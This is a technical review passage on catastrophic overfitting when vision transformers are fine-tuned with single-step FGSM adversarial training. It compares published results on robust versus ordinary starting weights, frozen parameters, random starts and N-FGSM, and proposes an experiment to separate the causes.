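| | Zhao and Bagchi | *Blacksmith* |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Robust, from ImageNet-1K at ε = 4 | Probably ordinary |
| Image size | 224 × 224 | Probably smaller |
| Epochs | 20 | 30 |
| Learning rate | Tenfold cuts after epochs 5 and 15, starting value tuned | Step schedule, chosen over a cyclic one |
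| Seeds | None reported, apparently one run | Three |
| Test attack | PGD-10, best epoch | PGD-30 with three restarts |
| Collapsed runs | 0 | 2 of 3 |

The image size in *Blacksmith* is inferred from its training time. Its FGSM runs took about 477 seconds per epoch on an NVIDIA P100. Zhao and Bagchi's ViT-B runs took 617 seconds on an A100, a much faster processor, with the same number of images and passes. The *Blacksmith* network must therefore have processed far fewer patches per image.

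It's hard to predict how image size would affect the result. At 224 × 224, the attacker controls 49 times as many input values as at 32 × 32, which should make an attack with the same ε more damaging. But enlarged CIFAR images are very smooth from one pixel to the next, and Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that removing high-frequency detail from CIFAR-10 prevented collapse at ε = 8 in a convolutional network.

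The learning-rate schedules may matter more. On CIFAR-10, Zhao and Bagchi cut the learning rate tenfold after epoch 5. In *Blacksmith*, an N-FGSM run on the same dataset and budget collapsed at epoch 8, by which point a schedule like theirs would already have cut the rate.

Chance is a weaker explanation, though it can't be ruled out for the closest comparisons. If Zhao and Bagchi's two ViT-B runs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 had the same risks of collapse as the *Blacksmith* runs (2/3 and 1/3), both would survive with probability 1/3 × 2/3, or about 22%. If each of their ten full fine-tuning runs at ε = 8 had a 50% risk, all ten would survive with probability about 0.1%. However, eight of those ten runs used a different network or dataset from the *Blacksmith* runs, and the tuning may have removed runs that collapsed. The two studies probably differ in some systematic way, but we can't tell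 what it is from the survival of all ten runs.

### Ordinary and robust weights under multi-step training

Several groups have compared starting weights, though with multi-step attacks. In *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned ViT-B and Swin-B on CIFAR-10 and Caltech256 with PGD-7 at ε = 8, starting from either ordinary or adversarially trained ImageNet-1K weights. The adversarially trained weights gave higher accuracy against PGD-10 in every combination of network, dataset and fine-tuning method. They also outperformed CLIP's image encoder, which was trained without attacks on a much larger dataset. With ordinary weights, full fine-tuning was the best of the six methods tested.

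Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) studied why ordinary weights do badly in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*. They trained for 50 epochs with seven steps of APGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size. On hard datasets, training from ordinary weights often failed even at ε = 4. On a dataset of 100 aircraft variants, ViT-B reached only 6.4% natural accuracy from ordinary weights, compared with 63.0% from robust weights, which they also took from ARES.

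They traced the failure to slow learning at the start of fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned on unmodified images, validation accuracy rose from the first epoch. At ε = 4, it first passed 5% around epoch 10 on Caltech256, around epoch 25 on a dataset of car models, and after epoch 30 on the aircraft dataset. The later it passed 5%, the lower the final accuracy, with a correlation above 90%.

Their remedy is to train without attacks for 12 epochs, raise ε linearly until epoch 37, and hold it at the target for the rest of training. The table shows robust accuracy for ViT-B at ε = 4 against APGD with ten steps:

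| Dataset | Ordinary weights, fixed ε | Ordinary weights, rising ε | Robust weights, fixed ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 41.64 | 41.69 | 57.73 |
| Cars | 4.90 | 19.10 | 49.30 |
| Aircraft | 2.80 | 13.20 | 43.30 |

Raising ε gradually recovers most of the natural accuracy. On Caltech256, ViT-B reached 78.7% from either kind of weights, up from 68.1% for ordinary weights with a fixed ε. The gap in robustness is still large, at 16 points on Caltech256 and 30 on the other two datasets. The increase has to be gradual. When Ngnawé and colleagues switched Swin-B on the car dataset straight from no attack to ε = 4 at epoch 12, natural accuracy ended at 1.9%.

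On Caltech256, the ramp also reverses the ranking of CLIP's ViT-B and the ordinary ImageNet network. With a fixed ε of 4, CLIP had 15.5% robust accuracy and the ImageNet network had 41.6%. With the ramp, CLIP had 46.6% and the ImageNet network had 41.7%. Part of the poor result that Hua and colleagues found for CLIP may therefore come from attacking at full strength from the beginning.

On Caltech256, starting weights matter far more than the number of attack steps. At ε = 8, ViT-B had 19.5% robust accuracy when Ngnawé and colleagues trained it from ordinary weights with seven attack steps, and 45.1% when Zhao and Bagchi trained it from robust weights with one. The recipes and test attacks differ slightly, but this 25.6-point gap is more than 20 times the 1.1 points that Zhao and Bagchi lost by replacing PGD-7 with FGSM.

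Robust weights are not always the best choice, though. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 1,440 fine-tuning setups, combining 40 pretrained networks with six datasets, two losses and three choices of trainable parameters. Convolutional networks with ordinary supervised pretraining on large datasets often did best. That ranking is based on five types of perturbation and many architectures, while Hua and colleagues compared robust with ordinary weights in the same transformer.

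The slow start that Ngnawé and colleagues describe differs from catastrophic overfitting. It happens under a multi-step attack, natural accuracy is poor from the beginning, and there is no sudden loss of robustness, because the network never had much. But it could be mistaken for collapse in a one-step experiment that reports only final robust accuracy. Some of the *Blacksmith* runs with very low natural accuracy may have had both problems. In the same study, PGD-2 learned CIFAR-10 well at ε = 8, so a slow start can't be the whole explanation there.

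### Why robust weights might delay collapse

Adversarial pretraining at ε = 4 penalizes a loss that rises steeply near an image, so it probably leaves the loss closer to linear than ordinary pretraining does. FGSM would then find strong perturbations from the first batch, whereas with ordinary weights its single step may be a poor attack at that point. Measuring gradient alignment at the starting weights would test this idea and take little compute, but none of these fine-tuning studies did so.

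Even so, fine-tuning may move the network away from its robust starting point. Hua and colleagues fine-tuned robustly pretrained networks on unmodified images to see how much robustness they would keep. For full fine-tuning of Swin-B on Caltech256, they attribute 99% of the final robustness to the attacks during fine-tuning and 1% to the pretrained weights. If the training attack stops working, full fine-tuning becomes similar to training on unmodified images, and the inherited robustness should soon disappear.

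The starting weights of the classification head also matter. Hua and colleagues trained only the head on attacked images, then fine-tuned the whole network. Across five datasets and several fine-tuning methods, this raised robust accuracy by an average of 2.44 points compared with a random head. Zhao and Bagchi repeated the procedure on Dogs at ε = 8, using FGSM in both stages, and robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 35.3%. PGD-7 in both stages reached 36.6% but took four times as long. They also started the second stage at a learning rate of 0.005 instead of 0.05, so some of the gain may come from the smaller rate, which would keep the weights closer to the pretrained ones.

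Work on convolutional networks suggests why that distance could matter. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 and saved the current weights and their running average every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, the current weights' accuracy against PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while their natural accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights' accuracy against PGD-10 stayed between 44% and 46% throughout.

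Pan then interpolated linearly from the averaged weights to the current ones. After the collapse, moving along this path removed 69% to 77% of the robust accuracy but changed the training loss by at most 7.5%. The training loss therefore does little to push gradient descent back to the robust weights once it has drifted away. If this explanation is right, robust pretraining would give the network a good starting point without holding it there, and the learning rate and number of updates would determine how far it drifts. Zhao and Bagchi's early cuts to the learning rate would then also help.

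This extension to fine-tuned transformers is untested, and Pan's results complicate it. Resetting the weights to their running average prevented collapse in a method with extra loss terms, but not with plain FGSM. Pan attributes this failure to the weights drifting in a persistent direction there, which eventually moves the average too. Random drift is therefore not enough to explain collapse under plain FGSM, the attack Zhao and Bagchi used.

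### An experiment that would separate the causes

No later study appears to have repeated Zhao and Bagchi's comparison, with or without an ordinary-weights arm. A factorial experiment, which tests every combination of the suspected causes, could settle most of the question. CIFAR-10 would be a good dataset for it, because ViT-B learns it well from ordinary weights under a multi-step attack and a slow start is less likely to confuse the result. The experiment would train ViT-B with plain FGSM at ε = 8 and vary three things:

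- the starting weights, either ordinary or robust, both from ImageNet-1K;
- the learning-rate schedule, with either early cuts like Zhao and Bagchi's or cuts near the end of training;
- the image size, either 224 × 224 or 32 × 32 with smaller patches.

With five seeds for each of the eight combinations, this takes 40 runs, 20 at each level of each factor. At Zhao and Bagchi's speed of 206 minutes per run, that is at most about 137 hours on one A100, and less in practice because small images train faster. Changing the patch size means altering the pretrained patch embedding, which could itself damage robust weights. A smaller version of the experiment would avoid this by keeping every image at 224 × 224 and varying only the weights and the schedule.

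Every combination would have to use the same initial learning rates, with every run reported. Each would also need a PGD-7 run to show whether the network can learn the task from those weights. Randomly initialized transformers could form a third group, but they would need far more epochs to reach a useful accuracy, which would make training length a confound again.

If the runs from ordinary weights collapsed under both schedules and the runs from robust weights under neither, robust pretraining would be the likely cause of the stability. If collapse depended on the schedule instead, ordinary weights might avoid it when the learning rate is cut early, and practitioners could use FGSM on the many pretrained transformers that have no robust version. Repeating the experiment at ε = 12, where robust weights failed on Caltech256, would show whether they prevent collapse or only raise the ε at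 which it begins.

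## Training only some of the parameters

Zhao and Bagchi repeated their Caltech256 sweep with three methods that freeze most of Swin-B: adapters, bias-only fine-tuning (BitFit) and linear probing. Each started from the same robust weights as full fine-tuning. With FGSM as the training attack, collapse began at a larger budget the less of the network a method changed:

| Parameters trained | Largest ε without collapse | Smallest ε with collapse |
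|---|---|---|
| All (full fine-tuning) | 8 | 12 |
| Adapters and head | 12 | 16 |
| Biases and head (BitFit) | 16 | 24 |
| Head only (linear probing) | 32 | None found |

Collapse was identified from curves of test accuracy over the epochs. The thresholds come from one network and one dataset, apparently with one run per budget, so the order of neighbouring rows could easily change if the experiment were repeated.

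The best PGD-10 accuracy in each run, in percent, was:

| ε | Adapters, PGD-7 | Adapters, FGSM | Biases, PGD-7 | Biases, FGSM | Head, PGD-7 | Head, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 74.8 | 74.5 | 73.0 | 72.9 | 71.4 | 71.3 |
| 8 | 57.8 | 56.9 | 57.4 | 55.5 | 53.4 | 52.3 |
| 12 | 46.1 | 41.5 | 45.0 | 39.4 | Not tested | Not tested |
| 16 | 37.1 | 26.9 | 35.4 | 24.1 | 31.1 | 27.2 |
| 24 | 25.7 | 5.9 | 23.7 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 11.9 |
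| 32 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 10.9 | 5.0 |

One-step training can be stable and still produce a less robust model than multi-step training. At ε = 16, BitFit didn't collapse, but it was 11.2 points less robust when trained with FGSM than with PGD-7. Adapters did collapse at that budget, and their gap was 10.3 points. Both gaps compare best epochs, so the adapters' gap doesn't include the robustness they lost afterwards.

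Freezing also made the task learnable at large budgets. At ε = 24, full fine-tuning failed even with PGD-7, but adapters and BitFit both reached about 63% natural accuracy with PGD-7. FGSM with adapters had only 7.0% natural accuracy at its most robust epoch, so that network either collapsed very early or never trained properly. The reason for BitFit's failure at ε = 24 is also unclear, because Zhao and Bagchi describe it once as overfitting and once as an inability to converge to a good solution.

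The order seems to depend more on which parameters are trained than on how many, since biases can change the network's features and the head cannot. BitFit collapsed at ε = 24 and linear probing did not, even though a model of this size has fewer bias parameters than head parameters. ViT-B, which is close to Swin-B in size, has about 100,000 bias parameters, while a head for Caltech256's 257 classes has about 198,000.

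### What freezing costs at the usual budgets

At ε = 8, where no method collapsed, freezing did not make FGSM a better substitute for PGD-7. The table averages the PGD-10 accuracies that Zhao and Bagchi report for Swin-B over their five datasets:

| Parameters trained | PGD-7 | FGSM | Loss from using FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.9 | 42.9 | 0.9 |
| Adapters and head | 48.0 | 46.3 | 1.8 |
| Biases and head | 46.5 | 45.1 | 1.4 |
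| Head only | 37.8 | 36.4 | 1.5 |

Full fine-tuning lost the least, including on ViT-B, where the four losses ranged from 1.7 to 2.0 points. The stronger reason to use adapters or BitFit at this budget is that they were more robust on average, whichever attack was used in training. Adapters trained with FGSM beat full fine-tuning with PGD-7 by 2.4 points and took about a quarter of the time.

Linear probing does well only when the pretrained features already suit the new task. On Caltech256 it was slightly more robust than full fine-tuning, but on CIFAR-10 it reached only 32.5% with FGSM, compared with 57.6% for full fine-tuning.

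The partly frozen networks showed no hidden collapse under AutoAttack. On Dogs and Flowers at ε = 8, the networks trained with FGSM scored within 1.1 points of those trained with PGD-7, except for BitFit on Flowers, which scored 42.9% with FGSM and 45.6% with PGD-7.

### Why frozen features should help

Zhao and Bagchi suggest that training few parameters regularizes the network by limiting how far its features can change, which keeps it away from the degenerate solution that FGSM training can reach. They did not test this.

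Let φ(x) be the vector that the frozen network passes to the head. Let w be the head's weights for the correct class minus its weights for some other class, so that the score is s(x) = w·φ(x) + b. FGSM's linear approximation is accurate only if the features change almost linearly within the budget. If J is the matrix of derivatives of φ at x, the features' departure from linearity is

$$r(x,\delta) = \varphi(x+\delta) - \varphi(x) - J\delta$$

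Because the head is linear, the score's departure from linearity is w·r(x, δ), and

$$|w \cdot r(x,\delta)| \le \|w\|\,\max_{\|\delta'\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\|r(x,\delta')\|$$

The maximum on the right depends only on the frozen network, the image and the budget, so it stays constant during training, whereas full fine-tuning can increase it. Training only a linear head therefore cannot add curvature to the features, which rules out one way that collapse can happen.

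The head can still exploit curvature that is already there. Suppose that two frozen features change along the attack direction as φ₁ = −t and φ₂ = t², where t is the distance in units of ε. A head with weights a and a − 0.5 and a constant of 1 gives the score

$$s(t) = 1 - at + (a-0.5)\,t^2$$

This is the family of curves from the earlier example of collapse, in which a multi-step attack succeeds once a exceeds about 3.41 even though the full FGSM step fails. The head can produce the curve at that threshold with weights of about 3.4 and 2.9. If robust pretraining had flattened the second feature to 0.1t², the head would need a second weight of about 29. All these heads give the same loss on the FGSM example, so weight decay, which Zhao and Bagchi used, pushes the head toward small weights and curves that a multi-step attack can't exploit. The protection therefore depends on the features being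 nearly linear from the start and the head staying small.

It also weakens as the budget grows. For smooth features, the linear part of the change grows roughly with ε and the nonlinear part with ε², so going from ε = 8 to ε = 32 would make the nonlinear part about four times as large relative to the linear part, even with the weights inside the network unchanged.

The bound doesn't apply to adapters or BitFit, because both change φ. Adapters add a small nonlinear network to each layer. With Zhao and Bagchi's reduction factor of 8, one adapter per layer would add about 1.8 million parameters to ViT-B, or 2% of the network. BitFit keeps the weight matrices fixed and shifts the inputs to the activation functions, so it can also change where the network bends, but in fewer ways than adapters can. This fits the order in which the methods collapsed, though there were too few runs to confirm the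 explanation.

### Evidence from layers in convolutional networks

If collapse starts in particular layers, freezing those layers should help. The best evidence that it does start in particular layers comes from a convolutional network trained from random weights. *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* describes an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with RS-FGSM at ε = 16. The researchers added random noise to the weights of one layer at a time and measured how much the loss changed. The early layers were less sensitive to the noise than the late ones when robustness peaked, but more sensitive after collapse. The largest singular values of the early layers' filters, which measure how strongly a filter can amplify its input, nearly tripled.

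In a network that had already collapsed, removing the largest 10% of the weights in the first five layers cut accuracy against FGSM by 22 points and raised accuracy against PGD to 2.65%. Removing small weights from the same layers had almost no effect, and removing large weights from layers 14 to 17 had less effect than removing them from the early layers. The loss of FGSM accuracy shows that the network's apparent robustness depended on the largest weights in its early layers, but the recovery against PGD is too small to show that those layers are the whole cause of the collapse.

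Linear probing freezes all of those layers. Adapters and BitFit train some parameters in the early layers but not the large weight matrices, and this could make such weights harder to form.

Part of the stability in the same study might come from the transformer itself. ViT-Small, trained from random weights on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and nothing frozen, had 25.7% accuracy against a 50-step PGD attack at ε = 8, 17.8% at ε = 12 and 0.0% at ε = 16. A convolutional network trained the same way had 0.0% at ε = 8. ViT-Small was a poor classifier, with natural accuracies of 39.3%, 25.3% and 14.3% at the three budgets, so the budget at which it collapsed may not carry over to a large pretrained model.

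### Robustness that comes from pretraining

Linear probing has another advantage in a test for collapse, because the frozen features supply most of its robustness. When Hua and colleagues fine-tuned the robust Swin-B on unmodified Caltech256 images, linear probing kept 47.1% accuracy against PGD-10 at ε = 8, compared with 3.9% for adapters, 0.8% for BitFit and 0.2% for full fine-tuning. With PGD-7 training images, linear probing reached 54.5%.

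If FGSM stopped working entirely during linear probing at ε = 8, robust accuracy would probably fall only to around 47%, so a collapse could be mistaken for a run with slightly low accuracy. The stability of adapters and BitFit is better evidence that FGSM keeps working, since both would have lost almost all their robustness without an effective attack.

It isn't clear how much training on FGSM images contributed to linear probing's 5.0% robust accuracy at ε = 32. Zhao and Bagchi do not report the control that would answer this, a head trained on unmodified images and tested at ε = 32. Training it would take only about 43 minutes.

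The pretraining attack also limits inherited robustness. The robust weights were pretrained with a three-step PGD attack at ε = 4. In Hua and colleagues' experiments on Dogs, linear probing was more accurate than adapters against AutoAttack at ε = 4 (73.5% versus 68.5%) but less accurate at ε = 8 (30.9% versus 36.3%).

With ordinary weights, there is almost no robustness to inherit. Hua and colleagues also tested LoRA, which leaves each pretrained weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds the product of two much thinner trainable matrices to it. The table shows their PGD-10 accuracies for ViT-B trained with PGD-7 at ε = 8:

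| Parameters trained | CIFAR-10, ordinary weights | CIFAR-10, robust weights | Caltech256, ordinary weights | Caltech256, robust weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50.5 | 51.6 | 25.9 | 36.7 |
| LoRA and head | 47.7 | 56.3 | 1.1 | 45.2 |
| Adapters and head | 29.1 | 52.6 | 10.9 | 46.5 |
| Biases and head | 31.2 | 52.9 | 16.1 | 47.2 |
| Head only | 0.2 | 35.8 | 0.5 | 48.2 |

A linear probe on ordinary features has almost no robust accuracy to lose, because its robust accuracy starts near zero and stays there even under multi-step training. The advice to freeze most of the network therefore applies only when starting from robust weights. LoRA on CIFAR-10 is a partial exception, since it came within 3 points of full fine-tuning from ordinary weights.

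Zhao and Bagchi did not include LoRA in their one-step experiments. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026), in its review of efficient adversarial training, groups one-step attacks with methods that reduce the attack's computation and puts LoRA-based methods in a separate group that saves memory.

Freezing parameters doesn't prevent ordinary overfitting either. Adapters trained with PGD-7 on Dogs overfit when the head started from random weights, although Hua and colleagues had expected methods that train few parameters to avoid this.

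### Telling a weak attack from a collapse

At ε = 32, the FGSM-trained linear probe was less than half as robust as the PGD-trained one, yet its accuracy curves stayed flat for all 40 epochs. Zhao and Bagchi attribute the gap to the weakness of the single step. To check this, they took the most robust FGSM-trained linear probe at each budget, attacked the Caltech256 test images with both FGSM and PGD-7, and compared the attacks in three ways:

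- the cosine similarity between the two perturbations, which is 1 when they point the same way;
- the loss under FGSM divided by the loss under PGD-7;
- the accuracy under PGD-7 divided by the accuracy under FGSM.

For both ratios, a value near 1 means the attacks are about equally strong. All three measures fell as the budget grew but were still high at ε = 4 and ε = 8, which is why replacing PGD-7 with FGSM does little harm there.

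A low cosine between FGSM and PGD perturbations doesn't prove that FGSM is merely a weak attack, because the cosine also drops in a collapse, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw with their convolutional network. The two cases differ in timing. If a single step is too coarse for a given budget, it is too coarse from the beginning of training, and with frozen features it should stay about equally coarse. In a collapse, FGSM and PGD agree at first and then suddenly diverge while the budget stays the same.

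The robust accuracies for linear probing fit the first pattern. Networks trained with FGSM had 98% of the robust accuracy of those trained with PGD-7 at ε = 8, 88% at ε = 16, 67% at ε = 24 and 46% at ε = 32. Natural accuracy at ε = 32 was also higher with FGSM (79.3%) than with PGD-7 (71.1%), as expected from a milder training attack.

Early stopping can recover a robust model from a run that collapses, because the network was robust at an earlier epoch. It does little when the attack is too weak, since no earlier epoch used a stronger one. The practical choices then are to take more attack steps or accept lower robustness.

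Zhao and Bagchi made this comparison only for linear probing. A weak attack probably also explains BitFit's large gap at ε = 16, where accuracy stayed fairly steady during training, but confirming this would require a separate measurement.

### Training the head first

Hua and colleagues' robust linear initialization consists of adversarial linear probing followed by fuller fine-tuning. A random head sends large, meaningless gradients into the network at the start, which can damage robust features. Starting with a trained head should avoid this.

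Zhao and Bagchi tried FGSM and PGD-7 in each of the two stages on Dogs, with full fine-tuning of Swin-B in the second. Robust accuracy is against PGD-10:

| Attack for the head | Attack for full fine-tuning | Robust, ε = 4 | Robust, ε = 8 | Natural, ε = 8 | Minutes, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7 | PGD-7 | 64.64 | 36.56 | 86.15 | 749 |
| PGD-7 | FGSM | 64.63 | 35.47 | 87.06 | 465 |
| FGSM | PGD-7 | 65.73 | 37.35 | 86.38 | 466 |
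| FGSM | FGSM | 64.56 | 35.34 | 88.11 | 182 |

Using FGSM for the head cost nothing measurable. Using it for the second stage cost 1 to 2 points at ε = 8.

Two-stage training gains a lot over full fine-tuning from a random head, but most of the gain comes from the first stage. That stage, FGSM linear probing, reached 33.4% on Dogs at ε = 8 and 69.0% at ε = 4 on its own. The second stage added 2.0 points at ε = 8 and removed 4.4 points at ε = 4. BitFit with a random head and FGSM reached 35.9% at ε = 8 in 98 minutes, slightly better than the two-stage FGSM run.

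On Dogs, the two-stage network of Hua and colleagues had exactly the same natural accuracy (91.55%) and AutoAttack accuracy (73.5% at ε = 4 and 30.9% at ε = 8) as linear probing alone, so the second stage, full fine-tuning at a very small learning rate, had barely changed the network. On CIFAR-10, where linear probing is weak, the two-stage network reached 60.9% accuracy against PGD-10, compared with 37.3% for linear probing and 59.1% for full fine-tuning from a random head.

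If linear probing does about as well as full fine-tuning on a dataset in ordinary training, adversarial linear probing is likely to do well there too. Checking this takes little compute. Hua and colleagues compared the two methods across 51 models on five datasets, once on unmodified images and once on attacked ones. The relative difference between the methods in natural accuracy after ordinary training had a correlation of 0.896 with their relative difference in robust accuracy after adversarial training.

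Zhao and Bagchi tested training the head first only at ε = 4 and ε = 8, where full fine-tuning from a random head was already stable, so these runs don't show whether it raises the budget at which collapse begins.

### Choosing which layers to train

SAFER, a method from Gopal and colleagues, trains all the layers of a vision transformer on attacked images for some epochs, then picks about 5% of the layers and trains only those, choosing again every ten epochs. It ranks layers by the size of the gradient of the adversarial loss with respect to each layer's weights, which takes little compute and estimates how sharply the loss rises when those weights change. It trains the chosen layers with sharpness-aware minimization, which moves their weights a little in the direction that raises the loss and computes the training gradient at that point.

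All of this training uses a 20-step PGD attack with a random start and a budget of 0.03 (about 7.7/255), so it addresses robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, SAFER raised ViT-B's accuracy against AutoAttack from 49.1% to 53.5%. For DeiT-Tiny, training the layers with the largest gradients gave 50.1% accuracy, compared with 45.4% for randomly chosen layers.

The PGD results are harder to trust because PGD-20 evidently overstates the robustness of SAFER's DeiT-Tiny. That network had 68.5% accuracy against PGD-20 but only 50.1% against AutoAttack, a gap of 18 points, compared with 4.5 points for ordinary PGD training.

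Whether SAFER would delay collapse under FGSM is an open question. SAFER ranks layers by how sensitive the loss is to their weights, and this sensitivity also rose sharply in the early layers of the convolutional network that collapsed. But SAFER trains the most sensitive layers and freezes the rest, whereas the linear probing results suggest that freezing the layers where collapse begins would be safer.

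## Random starts, step size and gradient regularization

Freezing most of a network makes FGSM more stable by limiting what training can change. Other safeguards leave every parameter trainable and instead change the attack or the loss. Researchers developed them for convolutional networks trained from random weights and have tested them much less in fine-tuning.

### Where the attack starts

FGSM computes the gradient at the unmodified image x. Its variants compute it at another point, x + η. In the table, g(η) is the sign of ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y), and "clip" limits every value to between −ε and ε.

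| Attack | Start η | Final perturbation δ | Usual settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0 | ε·g(0) | None |
| RS-FGSM | Uniform noise in [−ε, ε] | clip(η + α·g(η)) | α = 1.25ε |
| N-FGSM | Uniform noise in [−k, k] | η + α·g(η) | k = 2ε, α = ε |
| Carried-over start | δ from the previous batch | clip(η + α·g(η)) | α = ε |

The carried-over start comes from "free" adversarial training, Shafahi and colleagues' method, which trains on the same batch several times in a row and never resets the perturbation. Wong and colleagues doubted that a perturbation made for one batch was a sensible starting point for different images, and guessed that any nonzero start would work. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 with a step size of ε, FGSM training reached 42.4% accuracy against PGD-50 with carried-over starts, 44.0% with random starts and 0% with zero starts.

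### How long the perturbations are

One explanation for the benefit of random starts is that they shorten the perturbation. Its length can be measured as the root-mean-square (RMS) change per pixel value, which is exactly ε for FGSM because every value moves by ε.

For RS-FGSM with a step of 1.25ε, consider a pixel value whose gradient is positive. If its start lies below −0.25ε, which happens 37.5% of the time, it ends inside the budget, somewhere between 0.25ε and ε, with a mean square of 0.4375ε². Otherwise clipping leaves it at exactly ε. The overall mean square is 0.375 × 0.4375ε² + 0.625ε² = 0.789ε², and its square root is about 0.89ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion derived the general formula for any step α up to 2ε:

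$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = \frac{\varepsilon^2}{3} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} - \frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}$$

N-FGSM has no clipping, so the mean squares of the noise and the step simply add up, if the sign of the gradient is independent of the noise:

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = \frac{k^2}{3} + \alpha^2 = \frac{(2\varepsilon)^2}{3} + \varepsilon^2 = 2.33\,\varepsilon^2$$

This gives an RMS size of about 1.53ε. Half of the pixel values end up outside the budget, and a single value can move by as much as 3ε, or 24 units at ε = 8.

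A carried-over start with a step of ε produces only the perturbation values −ε, 0 and ε. A value at −ε or ε either stays there or returns to 0, and a value at 0 moves to −ε or ε. If the gradient signs of successive images are unrelated, the three values become equally common, so the perturbation's RMS size is √(2/3)ε, or 0.82ε. RS-FGSM with a step of ε has the same RMS size, and the two methods gave similar robust accuracy.

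### Testing the length explanation

Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that random starts help only by shortening the perturbation, which matters because the error of FGSM's linear approximation grows roughly with the square of the perturbation's length. To test this, they trained at ε = 8 using plain FGSM with a step of 7, about the RMS size of RS-FGSM's perturbations. With early stopping, this reached 45.4% accuracy against PGD-50, compared with 45.6% for RS-FGSM and 36.4% for FGSM with the full step. A shorter step has a drawback at larger budgets, because the network then trains only on attacks from a smaller budget than the one it will face.

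In *Make Some Noise*, de Jorge and colleagues reject this explanation because N-FGSM makes perturbations longer and still avoids collapse. The table below compares the two sets of experiments, which all use 18-layer ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. The clipped and zero-start results come from Wong and colleagues, and the unclipped ones from de Jorge and colleagues. The RMS sizes come from the formulas above.

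| Start | Step | Clipped | RMS size | Accuracy against PGD-50 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (FGSM) | ε | No effect | 1.00ε | 0.0 |
| Previous batch | ε | Yes | 0.82ε | 42.4 |
| Noise up to ε | ε | Yes | 0.82ε | 44.0 |
| Noise up to ε | 1.25ε | Yes | 0.89ε | 46.1 |
| Noise up to ε | 2ε | Yes | 1.00ε | 0.0 |
| Noise up to 0.5ε | ε | No | 1.04ε | 47.9 |
| Noise up to 0.5ε | 1.25ε | No | 1.28ε | 0.0 |
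| Noise up to ε | 1.25ε | No | 1.38ε | 49.7 |
| Noise up to 2ε | ε | No | 1.53ε | 48.1 |
| Noise up to ε | 1.5ε | No | 1.61ε | 0.0 |
| Noise up to 2ε | 1.25ε | No | 1.70ε | 49.8 |

The perturbation's length predicts the results with clipping well. With a step of 2ε, clipping puts every value on the edge of the budget, so the perturbation is as long as FGSM's, and training collapses. In a finer sweep of step sizes, Wong and colleagues found that steps above 11 units gave 0% robust accuracy. A step of 11 units produces a perturbation with an RMS size of 0.92ε.

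Perturbation length does not predict the unclipped results, since the longest perturbation in the table gave the best accuracy while training with shorter ones collapsed. Length does not fully explain the clipped results either. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own 30-epoch runs, RS-FGSM was stable at ε = 9, where its RMS size is 8.0 units, but plain FGSM collapsed at ε = 8, where it has the same RMS size.

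The noise in N-FGSM must also change the network, because perturbation length doesn't explain the method's stability even when measured from the noisy image, where N-FGSM computes its gradient. The linear approximation then has to hold only over the final step, but that step is ε long, the same as FGSM's. N-FGSM with noise up to ε was stable even with a step of 1.25ε.

### Noise as data augmentation

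De Jorge and colleagues treat the noise as data augmentation applied before the attack, so they don't clip the perturbation. Clipping N-FGSM's usual perturbation to the budget would reduce the average movement along the gradient direction to 0.5ε, half of the step. RS-FGSM limits this loss by keeping the noise inside the budget, and its average movement is 0.86ε. When de Jorge and colleagues clipped the perturbation at ε = 8, robustness fell, and it fell further as they increased the noise.

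Training on noisy images can also smooth the loss. To second order, averaging the loss over uniform noise in [−k, k] gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\eta[L(x+\eta)] \approx L(x) + \frac{k^2}{6}\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

where tr(H) is the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each pixel value. Minimizing the average loss therefore also discourages curvature, and doubling the noise makes this term four times as large. This could explain why a larger step needs more noise. The term covers only the sum of the second derivatives, so the loss could still be sharply curved in a few directions.

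The evidence for smoothing is indirect. De Jorge and colleagues plotted the loss at the end of training and found it distorted with FGSM and RS-FGSM, but not with N-FGSM or GradAlign. Noise without an attack step gave little robustness at larger budgets.

N-FGSM also needs some tuning. Noise up to 2ε worked in most of the N-FGSM paper's experiments, but those on SVHN at ε = 12 used 3ε, and those with a wider 28-layer network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 16 used 4ε.

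### Recovering after a collapse

*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (Li et al., 2020) proposes that random starts help a network recover from collapse. Most studies measure robust accuracy once per epoch, but Li et al. measured it every 10 batches over the last five epochs of two RS-FGSM runs, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Both runs suddenly lost their robustness during those epochs. One recovered within a few batches and ended robust, while the other ended without robustness.

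A random start can help a network recover from catastrophic overfitting. One proposed explanation is that the gradient at the clean image no longer points toward a strong perturbation, but the gradient at a random point nearby may still do so. Training on the resulting images then restores robustness. Recovery usually succeeds but can fail, so a long run is likely to lose its robustness permanently at some point.

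In one experiment, a network was trained with plain FGSM, without random starts, and switched to PGD training for a few batches whenever its validation accuracy against PGD dropped suddenly. It lost its robustness several times but was robust at the end of training. On the same learning-rate schedule, FGSM with random starts (RS-FGSM) and no PGD batches permanently lost robustness after about 15,000 batches.

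This shows that recovery can be enough for successful training, but random starts also make the sudden drops themselves much rarer, as Li and colleagues found when they added them to the run with PGD rescues. The length explanation, the smoothing explanation, or both could account for this.

Their finding also affects how to interpret fine-tuning results. Zhao and Bagchi plotted accuracy by epoch, so a collapse lasting a few batches could have gone unnoticed. If any occurred in their plain FGSM runs, which had no random start, something else must have ended them, perhaps the robust starting weights.

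### Penalizing misaligned gradients

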